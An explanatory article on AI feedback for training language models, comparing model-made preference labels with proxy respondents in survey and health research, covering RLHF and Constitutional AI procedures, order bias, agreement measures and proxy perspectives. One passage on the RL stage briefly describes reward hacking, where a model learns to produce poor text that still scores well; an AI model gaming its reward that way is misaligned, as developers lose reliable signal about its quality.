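# When AI preference labels can stand in for human judgments: what research on proxy respondents shows

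## AI preference labels and proxy respondents

A preference label records which of two or more responses to a prompt is better, or how good a single response is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use preference labels to train and evaluate their models. In the early 2020s people supplied these labels. Language models now supply many of them, and researchers call these model-supplied labels AI feedback. A developer who trains on AI feedback instead of human labels usually assumes that it adequately reflects what people would have preferred.

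Survey researchers make a similar assumption whenever they let one person, called a proxy respondent, answer for another. The target is the person or population whose preference, attitude, behavior or health the answer is meant to describe. Survey and health researchers have long compared proxies' answers with the targets' own, and their findings offer some guidance on when a model's label can stand in for a person's.

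### From preference label to trained model

The classic way of learning from preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. It begins with a person, the labeler, who reads a prompt and two responses, often from the same model, and picks the better one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a collection of Reddit posts. Someone has written about a best friend of more than four years, and the labeler compares two short summaries of the post. The first is a question about whether to wish the former best friend a happy birthday. The second calls the friend an "ex", adds that the poster is too needy, and gets a fact about their contact wrong. The label is the number 1, meaning that the first summary is better, but it doesn't record how much better or why.

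Developers then use a large set of such choices to train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The usual assumption is that the chance of a labeler picking response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

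Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response has a 0.5 probability of being chosen if its score equals the other's, 0.73 if it leads by one point, and 0.88 if it leads by two. For each label, the training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. If A leads by one point and the labeler chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

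In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without it, the language model can learn to produce odd or poor text that still scores well, which researchers call reward hacking.

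At this stage, the reward model judges the responses in place of human labelers, and it reproduces any regularities in their labels, including the mistaken ones. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF was for this reason already a step toward automated supervision, though it typically relied on tens of thousands of human labels.

### How a language model produces the label

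With AI feedback, a model compares the two responses instead of a person, and every later step can stay the same. For example, the procedure that Lee and colleagues developed at Google in 2023 used PaLM 2, a family of general-purpose language models, without training it specially for the task.

1. The researchers write instructions. Their short version for summaries tells the model that it is "an expert summary rater" and asks it to output 1 or 2. A longer version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as guidelines for human raters do. Below the instructions the researchers can add a few solved examples, and then the post and its two summaries.
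2. They may ask for reasoning. In that case the model first writes an explanation of which summary is better, and the researchers paste the explanation back into the prompt.
3. The prompt ends with the words "Preferred Summary=". The researchers do not wait for a written verdict. They take the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and to "2" as the next piece of text, and rescale them to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, for instance, become a label of 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second.
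4. They swap the two summaries, run the whole procedure again and average the results.

The swap is necessary because the order of the summaries affects the label. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18 percent of pairs. The smallest did so in 56 percent. In those pairs, the largest model mostly picked the first summary and the smallest almost always picked the second. Averaging the two orders removes this bias, but it cannot produce a preference if the model chose by position alone. If a model gives 0.8 to whichever summary comes first, summary A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, and the average of 0.5 shows no preference.

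The reasoning step does not guarantee a sound reason either. In one published example, the model's explanation criticizes a summary for stating that the poster's girlfriend had graduated from college, which the summary does not state. The model still produced a label, and the training data for a reward model trained on the label alone would not include the explanation.

A preference label can also rate a single response. In a variant of the procedure, Lee and colleagues asked the model to score a response from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They used this average directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model.

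Lower cost was a large part of the appeal of AI labels. At 2023 prices, the team estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, including the second run with the order swapped, compared with $0.67 for a human label. Human evaluators liked summaries from models trained on either kind of label about equally well.

### Labels that apply written principles

The Google labels could be checked against human judgments because people had already labeled the same pairs. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had used AI labels a year earlier with a different aim. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without collecting any human labels about harm. They wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it at two stages. First, a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful responses using the principles, and the rewritten responses became training examples. Second, a model used the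 principles to produce preference labels.

For each label, the researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The question was multiple choice, with the responses as options A and B. One principle asked which response was less harmful and told the model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The label was the model's rescaled probabilities for A and B. The researchers made 182,831 harmlessness labels this way and mixed them with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness to train a single reward model.

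When the researchers asked the model to reason before choosing, it put nearly all the probability on the option it reached, far more than its accuracy warranted. They therefore restricted these labels to between 40 and 60 percent, which kept the direction of each choice but removed most of its apparent strength.

It is less clear whose preferences such a label represents. The wise and friendly person is hypothetical, so nobody can check the label against that person's answer. Bai and colleagues tested how well their models could identify the better response in 438 comparisons, but members of the research team had written those comparisons and decided the right answers. The team also acknowledged that it had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. A constitutional label may therefore be a good application of a rule without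 representing any population's preferences.

### AI feedback in 2026

Both procedures are now out of date, at least in their details. Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* how the single training sequence of 2022 gave way to more elaborate ones, in which preference labels are one ingredient among several. By 2024 open recipes often used direct preference optimization, which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model, and added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In 2026 some developers train many specialist models and merge them.

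AI models now supply a larger share of preference labels than they once did. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. He estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent. According to his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many new teams skip human data entirely, partly because it is hard to collect well and the methods are opaque. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they don't consider AI labels fully equivalent.

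Anthropic still uses written principles, but in January 2026 it replaced its earlier list with a long document that explains its reasons for the values it wants its model Claude to have. Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses, and the company can train later versions of Claude on those rankings.

### Proxy respondents

The Current Population Survey, which supplies labor force data for the United States, is designed to use proxy respondents. One household member, who must be at least 16 and able to report on employment, answers for everyone in the household aged 16 or over. A mother might report that she works full time, that her husband is retired and that her grown son has a part-time job. She probably knows all this, but she may have to guess whether her son has looked for other work in the past month, and the survey records her guess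 in the same way as the answers she knows.

*Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?* (Triplett, 2010) gives three reasons for accepting proxy answers. Sometimes the target cannot respond because of age or illness, and leaving out people who cannot respond would bias the estimates. Sometimes the target could respond, but using a proxy saves money and time, as in the labor force survey. Sometimes the proxy may know more than the target, as when a parent describes a small child's habits or the family member who pays the bills describes the finances.

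Most AI feedback is used to save money and time. People can compare two summaries of a Reddit post, but developers use a model because it is cheaper and faster. Another argument for AI feedback is that the model may judge better than a person. Bai and colleagues wanted methods of supervision that would still work once AI systems exceed human ability at some tasks, where a person's unaided label might be worse than the model's. This argument is strong for checking whether a long proof contains an error, but much weaker for judging which of two condolence messages people would rather receive, because the label is then meant to measure their own preference.

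The two practices look like this side by side:

| | Labor force survey with a proxy | AI preference labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | One member of the household | A language model |
| For whom | The other members aged 16 or over | Usually a broad population, such as the users of a chatbot; sometimes no one in particular |
| From what knowledge | Living with the target, seeing and talking to them | Patterns in training data, plus the instructions and the responses in the prompt |
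| What is at stake | Estimates of employment and unemployment | The behavior of the models trained on the labels, or the result of an evaluation |

### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious failure is in the row on knowledge. A human proxy usually knows the target. The mother in the example has observed her son for years and can sometimes ask him when she is unsure. A model has usually had no contact with the people whose preferences its labels should convey, although training on an enormous amount of text by and about people may give it a better picture of the average reader than any single person has. Findings about wives, husbands and parents as proxies may therefore overstate how well models do, though they could conceivably understate it for targets who have written a great deal online.

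A single model can also repeat the same error across millions of labels. Thousands of households have different proxies, so part of their error cancels in the average, as when one overstates a husband's working hours and another understates a daughter's. Suppose that people prefer the longer of two responses half the time, and that a model's labels favor it 60 percent of the time. With 100 labels, chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points. With a million labels, chance moves it by only about a twentieth of a point, but the estimate is still about 10 points too high. The expected squared error of an average of n independent labels is b² + s²/n, where b is the shared bias and s² is the variance of a single label, so adding labels reduces only the second term.

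Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. The rule understates human bias, because human proxies share some errors, for example when many of them have the same flattering idea of how their relatives spend their time. The difference is therefore one of degree, although it is large when a developer relies on one model and one prompt. Drawing from 16 principles, as in Constitutional AI, varies the question, but the same model still answers it.

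Human labelers are often proxies themselves, which complicates comparing AI labels with theirs. A contractor who judges which answer would be more helpful to a programmer, or to a frightened patient, is answering for someone else. If an AI label matches the contractor's choice, both may still be wrong about what the programmer or patient would find helpful. Developers also seldom specify whether a proxy should answer as that person would or give the proxy's own opinion about that person.

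For these reasons, the comparison with human proxies can suggest predictions about AI labels but can't confirm them. If human proxies do worse on matters they cannot observe, AI labels may be less accurate on private taste than on visible faults such as factual errors. Testing this requires labels from the people whose preferences are being predicted.

### Labeling as survey work

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) defended the broader idea that labeling is a form of survey research. They wrote for machine learning researchers from the perspective of survey methodology, the study of how to collect data from people. They observed that a labeling screen looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of answer choices, but they conceded real differences. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves and aim to estimate a quantity for a population, whereas labelers usually judge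 something outside themselves, in long runs of similar items, so that a model can learn to predict labels for new cases. Both still need accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population.

Eckman and colleagues based their discussion of accuracy on a standard account of how people answer questions. A respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and match that judgment to the available options. Each step can fail, and tired or bored respondents take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option. Answers about opinions are especially easily swayed, because people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot, influenced by the question's wording and by earlier questions.

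Some of this carries over measurably to labeling. The paper describes an experiment by Kern and colleagues in which labelers marked more tweets as hate speech or offensive language when the two questions appeared on separate screens instead of one. Models trained on the separate-screen labels also performed better. The paper's evidence on other points was thinner, and many of its claims were presented as hypotheses.

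Their argument about representation is that bias arises when the traits that lead someone to take a labeling job also affect the labels that person gives. They imagine a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who signs up to label photographs of possible violations and sees violations where others do not. The labelers for InstructGPT were 22 percent Filipino and 22 percent Bangladeshi, which is not a cross-section of the people who use such systems. A developer who checks AI labels against a pool like this one is measuring agreement with those labelers, not with users in general.

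Eckman and colleagues argue that replacing the labelers with models would not remove these difficulties, because models learn from human data and can show many of the same response biases. PaLM 2's sensitivity to order is one example, though a model's order effect need not have the same cause as a person's. They also warned of model collapse, a narrowing of output that can follow when models train on other models' data. Lambert calls this worry outdated, because developers can avoid collapse by mixing in human data, drawing on several models and filtering for quality. These measures still don't establish whose preferences the AI labels reflect.

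In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, the practice of deciding which material a platform permits. They find that current practice falls short of established standards for survey research because developers do not define the population well, show that the labels measure what they claim to measure, or combine and interpret answers properly. As content moderation, RLHF builds norms into a system where outsiders can hardly examine them. Before raters start, they are told what counts as good behavior, and developers later filter out or merge their disagreements. From a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, the paper's authors conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge whether deployed systems respect a plurality of views.

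The development of Constitutional AI shows how much instructions matter. Anthropic at first asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues thought this had probably produced many labels favoring evasive replies. For later tests, they told workers to prefer a response that explained its objections over one that dodged the question if both were equally harmless. The human labels changed to match what the company now wanted. With an AI labeler, the instructions are in the prompt, so a developer can quickly change them and apply the change to every label.

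### Measures of agreement

Studies of proxy respondents and AI preference labels use several measures to compare a substitute's answers with those of the people it stands in for, and these measures can give conflicting results.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant error doesn't affect it, so if a proxy overstates everyone's working week by five hours, the proxy's answers still correlate perfectly with the true hours.

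Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sources give the same label. Lee and colleagues call it "AI labeler alignment" and report 78 percent for their best prompt on summaries. An earlier estimate put agreement between people at 73 to 77 percent. The comparison probably makes the model look better than it should, because the team kept only pairs on which the human annotator expressed high confidence.

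Kappa corrects raw agreement for the matches that the two sources' overall answer rates would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Two sources that both choose the first response nearly every time can have high raw agreement but a kappa close to zero.

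The mean signed difference is the average of the substitute's score minus the target's. A value far from zero indicates systematic divergence, meaning the scores differ in a consistent direction and collecting more labels won't average the difference out. A value near zero is only weak evidence that the two agree, because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

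## Deciding whose judgment the label should report

Each of these measures compares a label with somebody's answer, so a developer has to decide whose answer that should be before calling a label wrong. If a programmer asks a chatbot to fix an error, one response might give only the corrected line of code, while another adds four paragraphs on what caused the error. A model that labels the longer response as better may be right about which one teaches more but wrong about which one the programmer would choose, and collecting more labels won't resolve this because the two questions have different answers.

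### Answering as the person or about the person

Health researchers face the same choice when they write questions for proxies. In 2005 Pickard and Knight distinguished two perspectives. A proxy who takes the proxy-person perspective answers as the target would, while a proxy who takes the proxy-proxy perspective gives their own opinion about the target. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Informal carers’ perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies*, illustrate the difference with two questions about pain:

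- Proxy-person: if the patient could communicate, how much pain would they report?
- Proxy-proxy: in your own opinion, how much pain is the patient in?

If a man plays down his pain, his daughter could correctly answer "slight" to the proxy-person question and "severe" to the proxy-proxy question. Pickard and Knight called the difference between her two answers the intra-proxy gap, and the difference between her answer and his the inter-rater gap. If he reports slight pain, the proxy-proxy wording produces a large inter-rater gap even though she has judged his pain accurately.

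The better perspective depends on the purpose. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe define a proxy as someone who reports as if they were the patient, but a doctor choosing a painkiller might learn more from the daughter's own view. Carers disagree about which to use. Dagne and colleagues asked 29 carers of people with dementia which perspective would be most helpful for telling health professionals about pain. Eleven chose the proxy-person perspective (answering as the patient would), seven chose the proxy-proxy perspective (giving their own view), and ten thought either would do.

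### How much the perspective changes the answer

Most of the evidence concerns dementia. In *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) pooled 96 studies containing 635 comparisons between people's ratings of their own quality of life and their proxies' ratings. They measured the gap in standard deviations so they could combine questionnaires with different scales. Proxies usually gave the lower ratings. The average gap was 0.250 under the proxy-person perspective and 0.532 under the proxy-proxy perspective. It was largest, at 0.594, where researchers had not made the perspective clear.

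The perspective may not account for all of this difference. Most studies used only one perspective, so the comparison also mixes different questionnaires and patients. On one questionnaire, which the studies used only with proxy-person wording, proxies rated quality of life slightly higher than the targets did. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the proxy-person gap look too small. On the most common questionnaire, the two perspectives gave almost the same gap, although only three studies used proxy-person wording with it.

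Two studies used both perspectives, which makes the comparison fairer. In one, people with dementia rated their own quality of life at 34.7 on average. Their carers gave an average of 32.1 when answering as the person would and 29.5 when giving their own view, so the proxy-person wording halved the gap.

A smaller Australian study found a weaker effect. Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, recruited 63 aged care residents, each paired with a family member. The family members completed the same questionnaire twice. The proxy-proxy version told them to mark the box that best described their relative's quality of life that day, and the proxy-person version told them to mark the one their relative would choose. The researchers measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which equals 1 for perfect agreement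 and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one person's scores are consistently lower than the other's. The coefficient was 0.557 for the proxy-person version and 0.507 for the proxy-proxy version.

That is a small difference for a sample of 63, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Residents rated themselves at 0.768 on average, on a scale where 1 is full quality of life. Family members gave an average of 0.666 in their own opinion and 0.642 when answering as the resident, which is further from the residents' own score. Each perspective agreed better with residents on three of the six questions. Every family member gave their own opinion first, so the order may have affected the result. Together, the two papers suggest that asking for the target's answer usually brings a proxy somewhat closer to it, but a large gap can remain.

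Researchers don't always tell proxies which perspective to take, and it is hard to say how often they do. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy reporting in health*, reviewed 12 studies, of which eight asked for both perspectives and four for the proxy-person perspective alone. But they selected studies partly for containing such instructions, so these counts don't show how common the instructions are. The dementia review gives a better indication, since 18 of its 96 studies left the perspective unclear.

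None of the 12 studies reported checking whether proxies had followed the instructions. To see what proxies do, Ng, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, asked 19 carers to think aloud while they filled in a questionnaire about a person with dementia. The instructions told them to pick the response they thought best described the person. All 19 used their own observations, and nearly half also imagined what the person would say. Some then overruled the answer they had imagined. One carer doubted that her relative felt any loss of control, because the relative still talked of going on holiday alone, but the carer plainly didn't share that confidence. An answer on the form can therefore mix the two perspectives, and nobody recorded how much each contributed.

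### The same choice in a labeling prompt

The equivalent pair of prompts for a model that labels responses would be:

- Proxy-proxy: "Which response is better?"
- Proxy-person: "Which response would this user choose?"

Many AI labels come from something like the proxy-proxy prompt, with or without a definition of "better", but developers often treat them as if they came from the proxy-person prompt. In the example of the programmer's error, a model could reasonably pick the long explanation under one prompt and the single corrected line under the other.

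A third wording, "Which response would you want if you were this user?", resembles the proxy-person prompt but calls for a different judgment. In one study reviewed by Dagne and colleagues in 2025, researchers told some carers to focus on themselves and imagine how they would feel with the patient's diagnosis. A proxy who follows this instruction reports their own preferences in someone else's circumstances, which may differ from that person's preferences.

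Developers also need to specify whom they mean by "user." If 60 percent of users prefer response A and 40 percent prefer response B, no single label can match more than 60 percent of individual choices. A developer who wants to describe the whole population should instead ask the model what percentage of users would choose response A. Describing one person requires giving the model some information about that person.

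How well a model predicts a person's preferences depends on the type of information it has about them. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested this partly on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people from many countries talked with chatbots and rated the responses. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters picked the user's preferred response 54.4 percent of the time with no information about the user, 53.9 percent with demographic details, and 57.8 percent with examples of the user's past choices. Demographic details did help the smallest model, whose accuracy rose from 51.7 to 55.0 percent. All these figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed.

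*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains from richer information. In the study, 32 trained raters chose between responses or marked them as equally good, then explained their reasoning while watching a replay of their session. Showing a model a few of a rater's past judgments improved its predictions of that rater's new ones by up to 9.9 percentage points over a generic judge. The spoken reasons helped most, while records of what the rater had clicked and for how long often made the predictions worse. The models had more trouble predicting raters whose judgments diverged from the consensus. Proxy-person labels may therefore be least accurate for the people whose judgments generic labels already represent worst.

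Health researchers sometimes use proxies who, like a model in most cases, have only a description of the person they answer for. In *Health-related quality of life in COVID-19 in the United Kingdom*, participants read eight short descriptions of hypothetical patients and rated each patient's health as they thought the patient would. The researchers preferred this "proxy-person" wording because the participants had no real patient to assess. A developer who writes "this user" without a particular user in mind, or refers to a wise and friendly person as in Constitutional AI, also has no real person's answer to check the labels against.

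### Three roles for a human label

Besides choosing the perspective the model should answer from, a developer needs to know why the human judgment matters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that people's labels can have.

In the extension role, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A suitable instruction is "Which best fits company policy?" The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne places InstructGPT's labelers in this role because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to turn away labelers who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

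In the evidence role, labelers give the designers information they lack. When that information is a fact, such as whether a dose of medication is correct, experts are the best labelers, and disagreement among them suggests that somebody is mistaken. When it is what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive, the designers need a representative sample. Disagreement is then part of the finding, so they should keep the percentage who were offended and not just the majority verdict.

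In the authority role, labelers decide what the system should do. The developer has a reason to follow their choice because of whom they represent, whether or not they know more than the developer. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor lacks this authority. The group must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer probably has to agree to accept its decisions.

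A contested political question shows why the role matters. Suppose someone in the United States asks a chatbot whether their city should introduce rent control. Response A sets out the main arguments without taking a side, and response B recommends rent control. The chatbot company's policy is to stay neutral on contested issues. A model gives response A a label of 0.9, but 620 people in a representative sample of 1,000 US adults choose response B.

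| Role of the human label | Standard for the label | Is the model's label an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The company's policy | No. The policy favors A, whatever the public prefers. |
| Evidence about a fact | Research on the effects of rent control | The survey cannot settle this. It depends on which response describes the research accurately. |
| Evidence about preferences | The share of adults who choose each response | Yes. The label for A should have been about 0.38. |
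| Authority | The decision of the representative group | Yes, if the group decides by majority. |

The authority role leaves the least room for AI feedback. If a model had predicted the 62 percent for B exactly, the developer would have had all the evidence about preferences it needed, but nobody would have decided anything. On Coyne's account, authority depends on who makes the judgment, so accurately predicting a vote doesn't replace holding one. A representative group could still choose the principles and have a model apply them, as in a variant of Constitutional AI that takes its principles from the public. Coyne sees the model in that case as extending the group's judgment instead of the company's.

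Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Someone could object that the election had a winner and that a majority can be wrong about who it was. Coyne accepts that there is a fact of the matter but argues that the decision to refuse still raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A developer could separate the two issues by using evidence to judge accuracy and asking the public only about when the chatbot should take a stance. This would fit Coyne's broader advice to divide labeling into distinct qualities and choose a role for each.

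Instructions often leave unclear whose standards labelers should apply. The InstructGPT labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the company's standards, their own or the community's. Coyne suspects that this confusion explains some of the disagreement among labelers. The paper does not test the idea, but it is consistent with the large gap between proxies and patients in dementia studies where the proxy's perspective was unclear.

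### What people say they want and what they choose

A developer who has chosen a population and wants that population's own preferences must still decide what counts as a report of those preferences. People can describe their general priorities or choose between particular responses, and their choices don't always match the priorities they describe.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the PRISM data to compare the qualities people say they value with the ratings they give. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 participants rated how important they found seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, usually seeing several responses to the same prompt. The researchers measured features of each response's text and estimated how much each feature contributed to the ratings. Length had the strongest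 association, though it was not one of the qualities in the survey. With the other measured features held constant, a response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale.

Whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. The average relationship was close to zero when they used features of the text, such as the number of phrases that signal several viewpoints. It was clear when they used other participants' impressions of each model, with people who prioritized a quality giving higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The participants were therefore not simply wrong about what they wanted. They also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, so someone who asks for facts may choose a padded response because its length makes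 it seem factual, even if it isn't more factual.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, whereas their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this weight. Yet even such concrete feedback added only 0.13 percentage points to the 65.8 percent accuracy of predicting which responses a person would prefer, while a better general model with no personal information added 1.11. Longer histories and recorded reasons may help more than these figures suggest, since participants had a median of only six conversations each. He and colleagues found a much larger gain, but it was the best result among many combinations.

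Whether a label should report people's choices or their stated priorities depends on how it will be used. A developer who wants to predict which response users will pick next would naturally use choices, but one who worries that users reward padding they wouldn't defend on reflection may do better with stated priorities. Neither is perfectly stable, since people sometimes change their answers when asked again.

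### Writing the target down

A developer can record these decisions before producing any labels. For the rent control question, if the aim is evidence about what the public prefers, the specification could read:

- Population: adults living in the United States.
- Question: which of these two responses would you rather receive if you had asked this question?
- Perspective: proxy-person. The model estimates the percentage of the population that would choose response A, and does not give its own view of which response is better.
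- Kind of report: a choice made after reading both responses in full, not a general priority such as "balanced" or "concise".

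## Reporting other people's attitudes and behaviors

A specification like this determines whose answer a substitute should give, but the substitute still has to work out that answer, usually without having seen the target make the choice. People face this problem whenever they answer a survey for someone else. A woman asked how many hours of television her husband watched last week probably didn't see him watch all of them, but she will usually give a number. How she arrives at that number affects the kind of mistake she makes. Language models that answer surveys for people described to them make some of the same mistakes and a few different ones.

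### How a proxy arrives at an answer

People tend to attribute their own behavior to their situation and other people's behavior to their character. A man who arrives late mentions the traffic, while the colleague who waited for him concludes that he is unpunctual. Psychologists call this the actor-observer difference. Schwarz and Wellens (1994) used it in *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding* to predict how people's survey answers about themselves would differ from their answers about others.

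Memory is part of the explanation. The man can recall the mornings when he was on time, but his colleague may never have noticed them. Attention may contribute too, because an observer looks at the person, who is looking at the surroundings. Motive may also contribute, since people like others to be predictable and like to think that they themselves respond sensibly to events.

When a survey asks people about their own recent behavior, they can often recall particular occasions and what led to them. A proxy has fewer occasions to recall and relies on a general impression of the person instead. For example, if a husband who thinks of his wife as a great reader is asked how many books she read last month, he will base his estimate on that impression, whether or not she had time to read.

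Bickart, Menon and Schwarz had people think aloud while reporting their own or someone else's attitude toward groups such as labor unions and the Ku Klux Klan. People reporting their own attitude drew on features of the group in 42.1 percent of cases and on features of themselves in 14.0 percent. Proxies drew on features of the group in 11.1 percent of cases and on features of the person they were answering for in 37.5 percent.

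### Why older comparisons mislead

Survey researchers have generally assumed that people report more completely about themselves than proxies do, and the literature Moore reviewed in 1988 largely supported this. But Schwarz and Wellens point out that most of those comparisons were seriously flawed, because interviewers typically turned to a proxy when the person they were asking about was unavailable, so the people whom proxies described differed from the people who answered for themselves.

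Suppose that people who are home when the interviewer calls work 30 hours a week on average, and that people who are out, whose hours are reported by proxies, work 45. Even if every report is accurate, the proxy reports will average 15 hours more than the self-reports, and a researcher might conclude that proxies exaggerate. If proxies instead understate working time by 15 hours, the two averages will match and the researcher will miss the error. A developer can create the same problem by sending easy prompts to a model and hard ones to people, and comparing the two sets of labels.

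One remedy is to question both members of a couple about the same person. Researchers at the University of Illinois did this by telephone with 200 couples in the late 1980s and early 1990s, comparing people's answers about themselves with their partners' answers about them. For attitudes, the two reports correlated at .47 on average when the couple often discussed the topic and at .38 when they discussed it less. For behaviors, the figures were .49 and .41. A correlation of .47 means that one partner's answer accounts for only about 22 percent of the variation in the other's, so even couples who often talk about politics are often wrong about each other. Agreement varied a lot by topic. Reports of income correlated at .88 when couples often discussed it and .79 when they didn't, but reports of how many books someone had read for work or school barely correlated.

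A proxy's chance to observe the behavior may matter more than how close the two people are. Katz, Luck and Fulton (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies*, describe interviews with 35 pairs of household members about questions for the Current Population Survey. Pairs agreed most on whether someone used email or text messages, though some of the agreement on text messages is probably chance, since most people send them. They agreed less than half the time on whether someone looked up health records online, and on how many hours someone had volunteered. Unrelated housemates agreed slightly more often than relatives did, but 35 pairs are too few for this to be strong evidence.

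The other remedy is random assignment. In a survey experiment in Tanzania, Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned adults either to answer questions about their own work or to have another household member answer for them. Proxy reports made no difference to the employment figures for women but lowered those for men, mostly because proxies left out farm work. One would expect this kind of omission from proxies who know a man's main occupation but not everything he did that week.

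### Answers that fit together too neatly

If a proxy derives many answers from one impression, those answers should show excess consistency, meaning that they agree with each other more than the target's own answers do. Schwarz and Wellens describe a first test with 132 people in a Mannheim shopping district. Participants were randomly assigned to rate either how much they liked three German parties or how much their spouse did: the conservative Christian Democrats and, to their left, the Social Democrats and the Greens.

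People's own liking for the Christian Democrats was almost uncorrelated with their liking for the Social Democrats (−.07), but in reports about spouses the correlation was −.57. For the Christian Democrats and the Greens, the correlation was −.05 in self-reports and −.41 in reports about spouses. The proxies seem to have placed their spouse on a left-right scale and inferred the ratings from that position, at a time when many Germans agreed with different parties on different issues.

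The difference in correlations could also reflect gender. Of the 132 people, 103 were women, so the self-reports mostly describe women's views and the proxy reports mostly describe men's. If German men had more consistent party preferences than women, the correlations could differ even if every proxy report were accurate.

A second experiment avoids this problem but is very small. Both members of 20 Heidelberg couples answered eight pairs of questions about themselves and about their partner. Each pair had a general question, such as how interested the person was in politics, and a specific one, such as how closely the person followed election campaigns. Answers to those two questions correlated at .40 in self-reports and .71 in proxy reports. Proxy reports had the higher correlation in six of the eight pairs, though one of the two exceptions was sizable. Most of the differences were not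 individually significant, but the eight together favored the prediction (one-tailed p = .024).

The same couples reported how much television they and their partner watched on a typical day and how much each had watched the day before. The two answers correlated at .52 when people described themselves and at .83 when they described their partner. People know when a day was unusual for them, perhaps because a friend came to dinner, but assume their partner's day was like any other. In another experiment, 24 students estimated either their own or their partner's behavior in a typical week and then in the highest and lowest weeks of the past month. For snacks between meals, students describing themselves put the highest week 7.1 above the typical one, while those describing their partner put it only 4.7 above.

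Schwarz and Wellens concluded that consistency is not evidence of quality in proxy data. A proxy who knows little can still give answers that fit together very well. Survey researchers often treat consistency as a sign of quality because careless respondents give answers that don't fit together. Developers of AI labelers may be tempted to do the same when a model gives steady, coherent verdicts, but they can test the labels directly for excess consistency.

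### What moves a proxy's answer

The theory also predicted that self and proxy reports would agree better about the distant past, because people forget particular occasions over time and have to rely on a general impression of themselves. Most of the evidence from a survey of 271 volunteer couples fit this prediction. Partners' reports of how many books one of them had read for pleasure correlated at .14 for last month and .84 for last year. For days of work missed through illness, the correlations were .17 and .95. Reports of eating out did not show this pattern, probably because couples do it together and both remember it.

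Schwarz and Wellens acknowledge that high agreement about last year may only mean that both partners make the same guess. Part of the result also contradicted their reasoning. Questions about "usual" behavior call for a general impression, so they should have produced the best agreement, but the correlation was .40 for reading and −.05 for missed work.

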